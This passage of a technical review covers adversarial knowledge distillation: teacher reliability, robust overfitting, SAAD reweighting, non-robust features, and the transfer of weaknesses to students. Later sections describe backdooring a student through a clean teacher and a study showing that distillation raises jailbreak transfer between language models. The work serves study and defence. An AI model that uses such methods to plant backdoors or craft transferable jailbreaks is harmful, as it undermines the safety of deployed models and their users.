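The difference must lie in the rest of the probabilities. Zi and colleagues observe that an ordinary teacher puts more of its probability on the correct class. Goldblum and colleagues had similarly suspected that an ordinary teacher gives poor probability estimates for attacked images. A 99.9% probability that a picture shows a cat may be reasonable for the original picture, but it is a poor estimate once an attacker has weakened some of the evidence. A robust teacher has trained on attacked images, so its probabilities depend more on features that small changes leave intact.

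Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. A human label puts all its probability on one class, yet standard adversarial training with human labels gave the same network 45.83%, about three points more than the ordinary teacher's soft labels did, although the losses and training schedules also differed. The small probabilities that an ordinary teacher gives to the other classes are probably another cause. They may depend on faint patterns that an attack can easily change, and RSLAD trains the student to reproduce these probabilities even when the attack has removed the patterns. Zi and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this directly.

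This would explain why an ordinary labeller can work well in robust self-training. Its pseudo-label keeps only the predicted class, which is usually right. Soft labels also train the student to match the teacher's confidence and its ranking of the wrong classes.

Human labels seem to limit the damage. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) tested parts of AKD², an earlier method that combines the human label with the outputs of an ordinary teacher and a robust teacher on the attacked image. With only the human label and the ordinary teacher, the student's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.67%, compared with 50.21% for standard adversarial training. Replacing the ordinary teacher with the robust one gave 51.72%. The ordinary teacher was less useful than the robust one, but there was no sign that it weakened the student. This may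 be partly because the attacks targeted the student, so they did not always make the teacher mislabel the image.

Robust teachers can fail too, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* asks why.

### A robust teacher on someone else's attacks

Zhu and colleagues' main argument is that even a robust teacher may misclassify the attacked images used in distillation. The teacher became robust by training on attacks against itself, but the attacks in distillation target the student, so the teacher has never seen these images.

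In one study, a robust teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked CIFAR-10 images fell as training went on. Its accuracy on the original images stayed constant, since neither the images nor the teacher changed. The researchers attribute the decline to attacks on the student becoming harder as the student becomes more robust. Successful distillation may also contribute, because it makes the student behave more like its teacher, and attacks transfer more easily between similar networks.

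Zhu and colleagues divide the training images into three groups and propose a different target for each:

- The teacher classifies both the original and the attacked image correctly. The student should fully trust its soft label. This group shrinks during training.
- The teacher is right on the original but wrong on the attacked image. The student should partly trust the teacher and partly match its own prediction for the original. This group grows.
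- The teacher is wrong even on the original. The student should match only its own prediction for the original. The size of this group does not change.

They argue that a teacher can't be wrong on the original image and right on the attacked one, because an attack only makes predictions worse. This would be true if the attack targeted the teacher, but an attack on the student could occasionally push the teacher towards the right answer. A few images may therefore belong to no group.

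In practice, their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), replaces the three groups with a continuous weight:

$$w = P_T(y\mid x')^{\beta}$$

$P_T(y\mid x')$ is the probability the teacher assigns to the correct class on the attacked image, and $\beta$ controls how quickly trust in the teacher falls as that probability drops. The version based on AKD² multiplies the robust teacher's term by $w$ and adds $(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S(x'),\,S(x))$. This added term is essentially the second part of the TRADES loss and keeps the student's answers consistent between the clean and attacked images. The student's predictions are poor early in training, so $w$ stays at 1 for a warm-up period. For this version on CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasted 40 of the 200 passes through the data.

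An example with invented probabilities shows how the weight works. Suppose an image shows a cat. Without the other terms of the loss, the student's target is roughly a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities for the attacked image and the student's own probabilities for the original.

| Probabilities (invented) | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, original image | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
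| Teacher, attacked image | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Student, original image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Combined target with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Combined target with $\beta = 1$ | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

ARD would use the first row, so the student would learn "cat". Under full trust in the teacher's answer for the attacked image, the student would learn "dog". Under partial trust with $\beta = 1$, the teacher's answer has a weight of 0.30, so the student's own prediction outweighs the teacher's mistake. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight rises to $0.30^{0.1} \approx 0.89$, and the target is "dog", as under full trust.

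Zhu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in their main experiments. At that setting, the teacher keeps more than half the weight unless it gives the correct class a probability below about 0.1%. The formula therefore relies on the teacher much more than the three groups suggest. It also can't distinguish a teacher that fails only under attack from one that was already wrong on the clean image, because it uses only the attacked image.

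### How much the wrong labels cost

Zhu and colleagues found that IAD produced slightly more robust students than ARD on CIFAR-10, using the same network design for teachers and students. With a teacher that had 46.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the ARD student reached 48.05% and the IAD student 48.66%. With a more robust teacher, at 49.47%, the students reached 49.92% and 50.17%. All four students were more robust than their teachers. With the weaker teacher, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.13% with ARD to 82.09% with IAD.

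Those figures come from the version of IAD based on ARD, and little of its gain can come from relying less on the teacher. ARD uses the teacher's output only for the original image, and this version of IAD keeps that term at full weight, adding only a term that keeps the student's own predictions consistent. When Zhu and colleagues did reduce the teacher's weight in this version, accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack fell from 52.14% to 51.77%. Reducing the weight in AKD², where the teacher does label attacked images, raised accuracy only from 51.36% to 51.49%. Most of the gain seems to come from the consistency term. Giving it a constant weight of 1, regardless of the teacher's reliability, raised the ARD-based version's accuracy from 52.14% to 54.14% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by two points. Part of this gain may reflect a weakness of the PGD test, since accuracy under another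 attack rose by only 0.14 points.

Park and Min tested this more directly by correcting the teacher's labels. Whenever the teacher gave a wrong class the highest probability, they swapped that probability with the correct class's. In the invented example, the teacher's label for the attacked image would become 0.60 for cat and 0.30 for dog. When they added this correction to AdaAD for every wrong label on attacked images, the student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.06% to 50.13%.

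Another change by Park and Min raised robust accuracy more, to 50.82%. They attacked only the images that the teacher classified correctly before any attack, and used the others unaltered. When they also corrected the labels on attacked images, robust accuracy was 50.80%. These figures suggest that correcting teacher errors adds little to robustness, although Park and Min describe it as crucial. Used alone, the correction did raise accuracy on unaltered images by about half a percentage point.

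*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches near each training image for two altered versions. One is an attack on the student. The other, the favourable version, is one on which the teacher's loss is no higher than on the original, so the teacher is at least as confident of the correct class. Students that learned only from the teacher's answers on the attacked version reached 51.83%, those that learned only from its answers on the favourable version reached 51.84%, and those that learned from both reached 52.46%. If wrong labels on attacked images were a serious problem, the students that learned only from the favourable version should have done clearly better.

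Zi and colleagues (2021), Park and Min (2024), and Li and colleagues (2026) also reran the older methods with teachers and students of the same designs. The figures below are the robust accuracies they reported on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The teachers' training differed, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.62% | 50.01% |
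| IAD | 49.10% | 48.82% | 50.10% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 48.45% | 51.49% |
| AdaAD | not tested | 50.06% | 52.02% |

IAD is never more than 0.2 points ahead of ARD, and in 2021 it was slightly behind. AdaAD, which uses the teacher's uncorrected predictions on attacked images, leads in both of these comparisons that include it. But with a smaller student in the 2026 tests, RSLAD scored 50.28% and AdaAD 49.95%. AdaAD also uses a different attack, so the teacher's predictions may not be the reason for its lead.

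These wrong labels may do so little harm partly because some of them are partly right. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a permitted change can make a picture look like an object of another class. In such cases, a robust teacher that divides its probability between cat and dog may describe the image better than the label "cat" does. The teacher's other mistakes are harmful, but the two effects could largely cancel out. This explanation applies only to robust teachers. A fragile teacher changes its prediction in response to alterations that mean nothing to a person, so its wrong labels contain much less useful information.

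Some newer methods change the teacher as well. PeerAiD trains a tutor network alongside the student, which could keep the tutor adapted to the current attacks on the student. In the 2026 tests it scored 50.25%, slightly more than ARD's 50.01%. Its lead was larger on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, 27.97% to 26.42%. In *CARD*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a trained student's predictions to refine its teacher and then continue training the student. They warn that this can pass the student's errors to the teacher.

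### Mistakes that an attacker chooses

In all these experiments, nobody selected training images to exploit the teacher's mistakes. *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) showed that if someone has manipulated inputs in the training data, a clean teacher's mistakes on them can implant unwanted behaviour in the student. Distillation from a clean teacher is therefore not always safe against backdoors, although it has often seemed so because a teacher without the planted behaviour should not react to its trigger.

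The attack does not change the teacher, so a test for backdoors in the teacher would find nothing. Wrong labels did little harm in the earlier experiments, but they could do more here. Accidental errors partly cancel out over many images, whereas an attacker can choose errors that all teach the student the same thing.

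## Robust teachers that make students less robust

A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung used each of 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench to teach a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with six distillation methods, including ARD and RSLAD. The RobustBench leader, with 73.71% robust accuracy, produced students that averaged 43.17%, while a teacher with only 56.94% produced students that averaged 51.87%. Without a teacher, the same network reached 40.85% with standard adversarial training and 46.46% with the TRADES loss, so students of the most robust teacher were, on average, less robust than a network trained with TRADES alone.

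Zi and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this in 2021. In their tests, a moderately large teacher could be better than a very large one, an effect they called robust saturation. The usual explanation is that a small network can't imitate a much larger one.

Teacher size doesn't explain Lee and Chung's results, though. Four of their teachers had the same design and the same 36 million weights, yet their students' averages ranged from 41.81% to 48.50%. The student averaged 45.37% with a teacher no bigger than itself and 50.34% with a teacher that had 185 million weights.

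### Robust overfitting and the teacher's age

Much of the difference between teachers appears late in training, through robust overfitting. In standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), robust accuracy on test images usually peaks about halfway through, soon after the learning rate is first cut, and then falls.

In a second paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung examined which test images a network loses in this way. They compared the version saved at the peak with the version at the end. The final network misclassified 10.21% of the test images under attack that the earlier version had classified correctly, and it gained only 3.30%. It still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly when they were unaltered. Overfitting had reduced how much alteration the network could withstand but left its ability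 to recognise the objects intact.

They then used both versions as ARD teachers for new students of the same design. The teacher from the peak reduced robust overfitting in its student, and the teacher from the final epoch made it worse. Both teachers came from a single training run, so they had the same size, training data and starting weights. The final version was less robust on test images, but it fit the training images better, which are the images it labels for the student.

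Soft labels from a robust teacher nearly eliminated robust overfitting in the RSLAD experiments described earlier, but some of the strongest teachers on RobustBench don't have this effect.

### Attacks that leave the teacher unmoved

Lee and Chung attacked the trained students and gave the altered training images to two of the harmful teachers. These teachers classified 98.73% and 99.39% of the images correctly, so wrong labels can't explain the failures. The harmful teachers differ from the helpful ones in how confident they remain on attacked images.

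To measure this, Lee and Chung check whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that an attack on the student finds and $\delta_T$ the change that an attack on the teacher finds. An image is transferable if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\big\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\big\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An image counts as transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's probabilities at least as close to the values the teacher's own attack would produce as to their original values. The teacher's top answer doesn't have to change. For example, a picture of a cat qualifies if the student's attack lowers the teacher's probability for "cat" from 95% to 60% and the teacher's own attack would have lowered it to 50%, because 60% is closer to 50% than to 95%.

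The table covers four teachers, each named after the first researcher listed on its paper. The student results are for RSLAD, and the fall after the peak is measured in percentage points under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's fall after its peak | Transferable images | Adversarial variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 19.9% | 0.083 |
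| Rebuffi | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 67.7% | 0.027 |
| Gowal | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 14.9% | 0.306 |
| Chen | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.006 |

Across all 15 teachers, the students' average robust accuracy has a correlation of about 0.94 with the share of transferable images and about −0.3 with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

The last column measures how much a student depends on the particular images it trained on. Lee and Chung split the training set in half, distilled one student on each half, attacked both, and compared their predictions on the same test images. If the predictions differ a lot, the students have learned peculiarities of their own half. Confident teachers led to high variance between the students' predictions, which was associated with robust overfitting.

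Lee and Chung tested the effect of confidence directly by taking the Rebuffi teacher, whose students do well, and mixing a growing share of the true label into its soft labels. As that share grew, the targets became more accurate, but the variance rose steadily and training became less stable.

The share of transferable images is harder to interpret as a cause, because it depends on the student as well as the teacher. An overfitted student probably has unusual weaknesses, and attacks on those would have little effect on any teacher. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because poor students lower transferability. Lee and Chung also trained a student of the Bartoldson teacher for 90 epochs on all 50,000 images, then continued training with different sets of them. The student reached 44.00% robust accuracy after continuing with the 4,839 transferable images, 43.05% with the other 45,161,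 and 44.42% with all of them. The transferable images were far more useful per image, but selecting them did not make the student more robust than using all the images.

### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung's remedy is Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), which keeps every image but gives more weight to those on which the teacher is uncertain:

$$L_{\text{SAAD}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_{\text{AD}}(x_i),\qquad w_i = H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big) = -\sum_c p_{i,c}\log p_{i,c}$$

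$L_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing distillation method, and $p_{i,c}$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$ on the attacked image. $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. A teacher that gives 99% to "cat" and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. A teacher that gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "frog" has an entropy of 0.90, so that image counts more than eleven times as much.

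Entropy is used here as a proxy for transferability because finding $\delta_T$ for every image would require extra attacks on a large teacher. The proxy is rough, and correctly ranks a transferable image against a non-transferable one about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also derive a formal link between entropy and transferability, but they concede that it is uninformative for very confident teachers, which are the ones that make students less robust.

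SAAD's rule is nearly the opposite of partial trust, which relies on the teacher most when it gives the correct class a high probability. SAAD protects the student from correct but overconfident predictions, while partial trust protects it from wrong ones.

With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy to 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for IGDM, the best earlier method, which also matches how the teacher's outputs change under attack. With the Gowal teacher, the figures were 50.35% and 44.76%. The weighting accounts for only part of the gain, because SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs. IGDM with the same averaging reached 48.18% with the Gowal teacher, so averaging doesn't explain about 2.2 points of the 5.6-point gain.

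SAAD outperformed IGDM by 2.8 points on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset and by 0.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has even more classes. Also correcting the teacher's wrong labels, as Park and Min proposed, lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 50.35% to 50.07%, so wrong labels were not limiting the student's performance.

SAAD adds almost nothing when the teacher is already suitable. With a larger version of the Chen network as teacher, SAAD scored 52.69% and IGDM scored 52.55%. Both figures are higher than SAAD's result with the most robust teacher, so choosing a suitable teacher would help more than reweighting. SAAD is mainly useful when the teacher can't be changed.

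### Images that no student learns to classify robustly

The first paper showed that confident teachers cause overfitting but left the reason open. Lee and Chung look for it in the training images.

For each of four network designs, the researchers trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each. The methods were standard adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the table above. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy and attacked the training images. An image is "learnable" if all 60 models classified it correctly under attack, and "unlearnable" if none did.

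| Student network | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The networks run from small at the top to large at the bottom. The paper prints the same two counts for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one of those rows probably contains a copying error, but the trend is clear without it. Larger networks have fewer unlearnable images, so most of these images contain information that a large network can use robustly and a small one can't, and are not mislabelled or meaningless.

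The number of unlearnable images also rises with the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, 38 images were unlearnable with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, 5,217 at 8/255, and 7,865 at 10/255.

"Unlearnable" describes these images at the peak of training. If training continues, the network eventually classifies them correctly, but by memorising them. To show this, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran standard adversarial training on the result. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled labels. Its robust accuracy on test images followed the same path as with the true labels, so for a small student, the correct labels on unlearnable images were no more useful than random ones. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage.

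They also varied the number of unlearnable images, starting with only learnable images and replacing up to 20% of them. Robust accuracy on test images fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, both in standard adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, it stayed stable even at 20%, and robust accuracy on the training images levelled off below 100%, which means the student had not learned some of them.

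### Two teachers in a solvable model

Lee and Chung explain the difference with a model that has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input consists of a few patches, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers. One patch carries the evidence for the class and the others contain random noise. In a learnable example the evidence patch is $\alpha y\mathbf{u}$, and in an unlearnable one it is $\alpha y\mathbf{v}$. The directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are at right angles, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the evidence.

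The student is a two-layer network. Its score for an input is the sum of the cubes of its filters' responses to the patches:

$$f(X)=\sum_{r}\sum_{p}\langle \mathbf{w}_r,\mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

The sign of the score gives the predicted class, +1 or −1. Every filter $\mathbf{w}_r$ must stay orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$, so the evidence patch of an unlearnable example adds nothing to the score. This constraint represents the limits of a small network.

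Both teachers are robust, and both are confidently correct on learnable examples. The "good" teacher can't use $\mathbf{v}$ either, so it gives each class a probability of one half on unlearnable examples. The "bad" teacher can use $\mathbf{v}$ and is confidently correct on those too, so it is the better classifier when each teacher is judged on its own.

Let $p$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $z=yf(\tilde X)$ the student's score in favour of that class on the attacked input $\tilde X$. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a score into a probability, the distillation loss and its gradient are

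$$L=p\log(1+e^{-z})+(1-p)\log(1+e^{z}),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=-p\,\sigma(-z)+(1-p)\,\sigma(z)=\sigma(z)-p$$

The last step uses $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. The gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training raises the score when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

| Student's score $z$ | Student's probability | Gradient if $p=0.98$ | Gradient if $p=0.5$ |
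|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.86 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.10 | +0.38 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 | 0 | +0.48 |

On an unlearnable example, the student starts near $z=0$ because it can't use the evidence. With the good teacher, the gradient at $z=0$ is zero, and training brings the score back if it drifts. With the bad teacher, the gradient at $z=0$ is −0.48, and it doesn't reach zero until the student is also 98% sure.

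Training therefore has to raise a score that the evidence can't raise, and only the noise patches are left. Each update adds a little of the noise $\mathbf{x}_p$ to the filters, in proportion to

$$\big(p-\sigma(z)\big)\,y\cdot 3\langle\mathbf{w}_r,\mathbf{x}_p\rangle^2\,\mathbf{x}_p$$

The squared factor makes this slow at first and then much faster, since a filter that already responds to the noise changes more at the next update. Meanwhile, the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ quickly, its scores on learnable examples approach the teacher's, and the gradients from those examples shrink. The unlearnable examples then cause most of the changes, which fits the observation that robust overfitting starts late in training.

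The memorised noise does little harm on ordinary inputs, because new inputs contain different noise. But an attacker can deliberately add the memorised pattern to a new input. The pattern is spread over many numbers, so small changes to each add up to a large change in the score, which can outweigh the real evidence. Similarly, the final network recognised the forgotten test images easily until someone altered them.

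### What the theorem proves and assumes

By the theorem, with high probability, the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ from either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's response to noise stays as small as it was at the start, and its robust test error tends to zero. With the bad teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable example, and its robust test error is at least about one half, no better than guessing. A companion theorem shows that adversarial training with true labels succeeds if every example is learnable and fails in the same way if a few aren't.

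The bad teacher fails in the theoretical model because its soft labels are almost identical to the true labels. The proof shows that, on unlearnable examples, the gradients from the two sets of labels differ only by an amount that shrinks exponentially with $d$. The theorem therefore explains why a confident teacher gives no benefit over standard adversarial training, but it doesn't show that such a teacher makes the student less robust. The experiments agree fairly well with the theorem. ARD with the Gowal teacher gave 40.79% robust accuracy, compared with 40.85% for standard adversarial training.

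Several of the conditions are far from real image classification:

- The number of dimensions $d$ must be at least roughly the square of the number of examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 images, whose square is 2.5 billion.
- Only a handful of examples may be unlearnable, at most about $\log d$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the training set is.
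- The attacker's budget must be larger than the noise and smaller than the evidence, and the teacher's score on examples where it is confident must be at least of order $d$.
- The student can't use $\mathbf{v}$ at all, whereas a real small network probably uses difficult features badly rather than never. The test error also counts learnable examples only.
- The guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited training time, although this is longer than the bad teacher's student needs to memorise the noise.

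The model's most important simplification may be its training attack, which can change only the evidence patch, and only along the patch's existing direction. The test-time attack can change everything, including the patches whose noise the student has memorised. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such a mild training attack must come from the teacher's labels. But a real training attack would also exploit memorised noise, and the student would then learn to rely on that noise less. The model may therefore overestimate the damage.

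The paper's simulation used 200 examples in 100 dimensions, well outside the theorem's conditions, and produced the same contrast between the teachers, which is reassuring on some of these points. But it kept the restriction on the student, so it can't show how much the contrast depends on that restriction.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The theory suggests a practical test for teachers. A practitioner first trains one network of the student's design with standard adversarial training, stops at its peak, and collects the training images it gets wrong under attack. This takes much less compute than training 60 models and finds many of the same images. The practitioner then runs each candidate teacher on the attacked versions of these images and averages the entropy of its predictions. The teacher with the highest average entropy should produce the most robust student.

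Lee and Chung tested this on 19 robust classifiers. The teacher's entropy correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, and the correlation changed little whether the reference network came from standard adversarial training or TRADES. The teacher's own accuracy, with or without an attack, predicted the student's robust accuracy poorly.

Another comparison covered two teachers and five distillation methods. One teacher was a large Gowal network with 66.10% robust accuracy and an entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The other was the larger Chen network, with 57.71% and an entropy of 1.882. Students of the Gowal network averaged 40.68% robust accuracy, and their accuracy under a PGD attack fell 7.23 points from its peak. Students of the Chen network averaged 50.59%, with a drop of 0.53 points. The choice of teacher changed average robust accuracy by about 10 points, while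 the choice of method changed robust accuracy by at most 5.5 points with either teacher.

If unlearnable images cause the problem, it should almost disappear when the attack is small enough that there are hardly any. With changes of up to 2/255, students of the Chen and Gowal teachers in the earlier table scored 80.18% and 79.46%. At 8/255, they scored 55.47% and 41.85%.

High entropy alone can't make a good teacher, because a teacher that gave every class the same probability on every image would get the highest possible score and teach the student nothing. The theory also requires confidence on learnable images, and all the candidate teachers were already robust classifiers. The correlations also don't establish that uncertainty on the unlearnable images matters in particular, because a teacher that is uncertain on those images may be less confident on all images. Lee and Chung compared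 their test with the teacher's accuracy, but comparing it with the teacher's average entropy on all training images would help separate the two explanations.

The harmful teachers in these experiments all resist attacks better than any of their students, and their labels are almost always right, even on images made to fool the student. The harm comes from pairing a confident teacher with a student that can't use the same evidence. A larger student should therefore be harmed less by the same teacher. Testing this would require students of several sizes, but Lee and Chung's accuracy results are all for small ones.

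Their students also trained only on the original photographs (50,000 for CIFAR-10). A student with millions of generated images sees each one less often and has less chance to memorise its noise, so a confident teacher may do less harm there. Training on 100 million generated images made the Gowal teacher a robust classifier, but it was one of the worst of the 15 teachers.

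## Weaknesses that pass through data that looks correct

A student can also pick up a teacher's weakness from the training inputs themselves, and checking the labels would not reveal it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used trained classifiers to rebuild the CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained new networks on the rebuilt images without adversarial attacks. Students were fairly robust when the images were built from a robust classifier's features, but those trained on images built from an ordinary classifier's features had almost no robustness, even though they did well on unaltered test photographs.

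### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

By a feature, Ilyas and colleagues mean any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they define

$$\text{useful: }\; \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho, \qquad \text{robustly useful: }\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

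for some positive numbers $\rho$ and $\gamma$. A useful feature tends to agree with the label. A robustly useful feature still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst change the threat model allows. Non-robust features are useful on ordinary inputs but lose that agreement under attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why a network would rely on such features. Suppose each input consists of a large number and a small one. The large number averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The small number averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the small number alone gives the right class about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the large one. The best classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, so a typical input of class +1 scores $1\times1+40\times0.1=5$.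 If an attacker lowers the small number by 0.2, the score falls to −3 and the classifier picks the wrong class. Lowering the large number by the same amount reduces the score by only 0.2.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network uses both numbers. In adversarial training, the attack can reverse the small number at every update, so relying on it raises the loss.

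To rebuild a photograph $x$, the researchers started from another photograph, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until the classifier computed nearly the same features for both:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $g$ gives the values in the classifier's last layer before its output. The new image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$. The starting photograph was unrelated to that label, so anything in it that the classifier did not use could not help a student predict the class. Students whose architecture differed from the classifier's gave the same results, which suggests that the images did not simply encode the classifier's weights.

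In a stricter test, Ilyas and colleagues made the visible content useless or misleading. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then used that class as the label. A person would see a cat labelled "dog". In one version they picked the new class at random. In another they followed a fixed rule, such as changing every "cat" label to "dog", so the visible content always pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how students trained on these images performed on unaltered test photographs.

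| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, class from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, a student that relied on the features people see would have labeled the test cats as dogs and scored close to zero.

These training images look wrong because the researchers set the faint patterns against the visible ones. In an ordinary photograph, both kinds of pattern agree with the label, and people can't see the faint ones. A network trained on perfectly labelled photographs can therefore still score 0% under attack. For the same reason, a teacher and a student may fail on the same attacks because they learned from similar pictures, even if neither taught the other anything. Ilyas and colleagues found some support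 for this explanation. They trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50, and the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

### Objections to the explanation

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit errors in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist but add that Nakkiran's do not transfer to other models and can't teach a student to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Unlike non-robust features, such blind spots have no obvious way into a student's training data, though models that start from the same weights may be an exception.

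Another objection comes from *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), which found that the alterations also add faint robust features to the random-class images, and that these features explain at least 23.5 of about 88 percentage points of accuracy. The fixed-rule result is harder to explain this way, because the robust features in those images mostly point to the wrong class.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) treats the result as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. On this view, wrong labels carry information about the classifier that made the errors, much as soft labels do, so the student may be learning partly from the classifier and not only from patterns in the images.

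*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues extracted from supervised classifiers are useful in general. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should also be able to learn good representations from them alone.

The objections don't overturn the basic finding that students became accurate and fragile by training on images that a fragile classifier helped to make. But they make it uncertain how much of the fragility came from the photographs and how much from the classifier.

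### Jailbreaks after training on harmless answers

If models share weaknesses because they process inputs similarly, making a student process text more like its teacher should make their weaknesses more alike. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give responses it was trained to refuse.

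They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in one of its later layers, and compared these lists of neighbours between two models:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

One study ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, sampled ten responses to each prompt, and had a judge model score how harmful and helpful the responses were. Highly similar models never differed much in which jailbreaks worked on them, although some dissimilar models also shared many weaknesses.

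Three teachers were then distilled into students from other model families: Llama-3.1 8B into Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-2 27B into Qwen-2.5 14B, and Qwen-2.5 7B into Llama-3.2 3B. The students trained on their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, together with 5,120 of their own refusals of harmful requests, which preserved their refusal behaviour. The teachers were given no harmful requests. In the Gemma-to-Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation within one family hardly changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already much alike.

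Jailbreak transfer rose in all three pairs, but Angell and colleagues measured it from student to teacher, by selecting jailbreaks that worked well on the student and checking how often these also worked on the teacher. The increase appeared both with the known prompts and with jailbreaks made specifically for the distilled student. They infer from this that the student inherits its teacher's vulnerabilities.

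The inference is plausible, but there is another possible explanation for the measurement. Distillation could have made the student resist some jailbreaks that had worked on it but not on the teacher. The remaining jailbreaks would then work on the teacher more often on average, even though the student had gained no new weakness. The direct test for shared failures is to try jailbreaks that work on the teacher against the student, and against a comparison student with a different teacher.

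### Traits carried by number sequences

The teachers in these experiments wrote ordinary answers, which contain a lot of visible information about how a model handles language. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a trait passes through data that has no visible connection to it.

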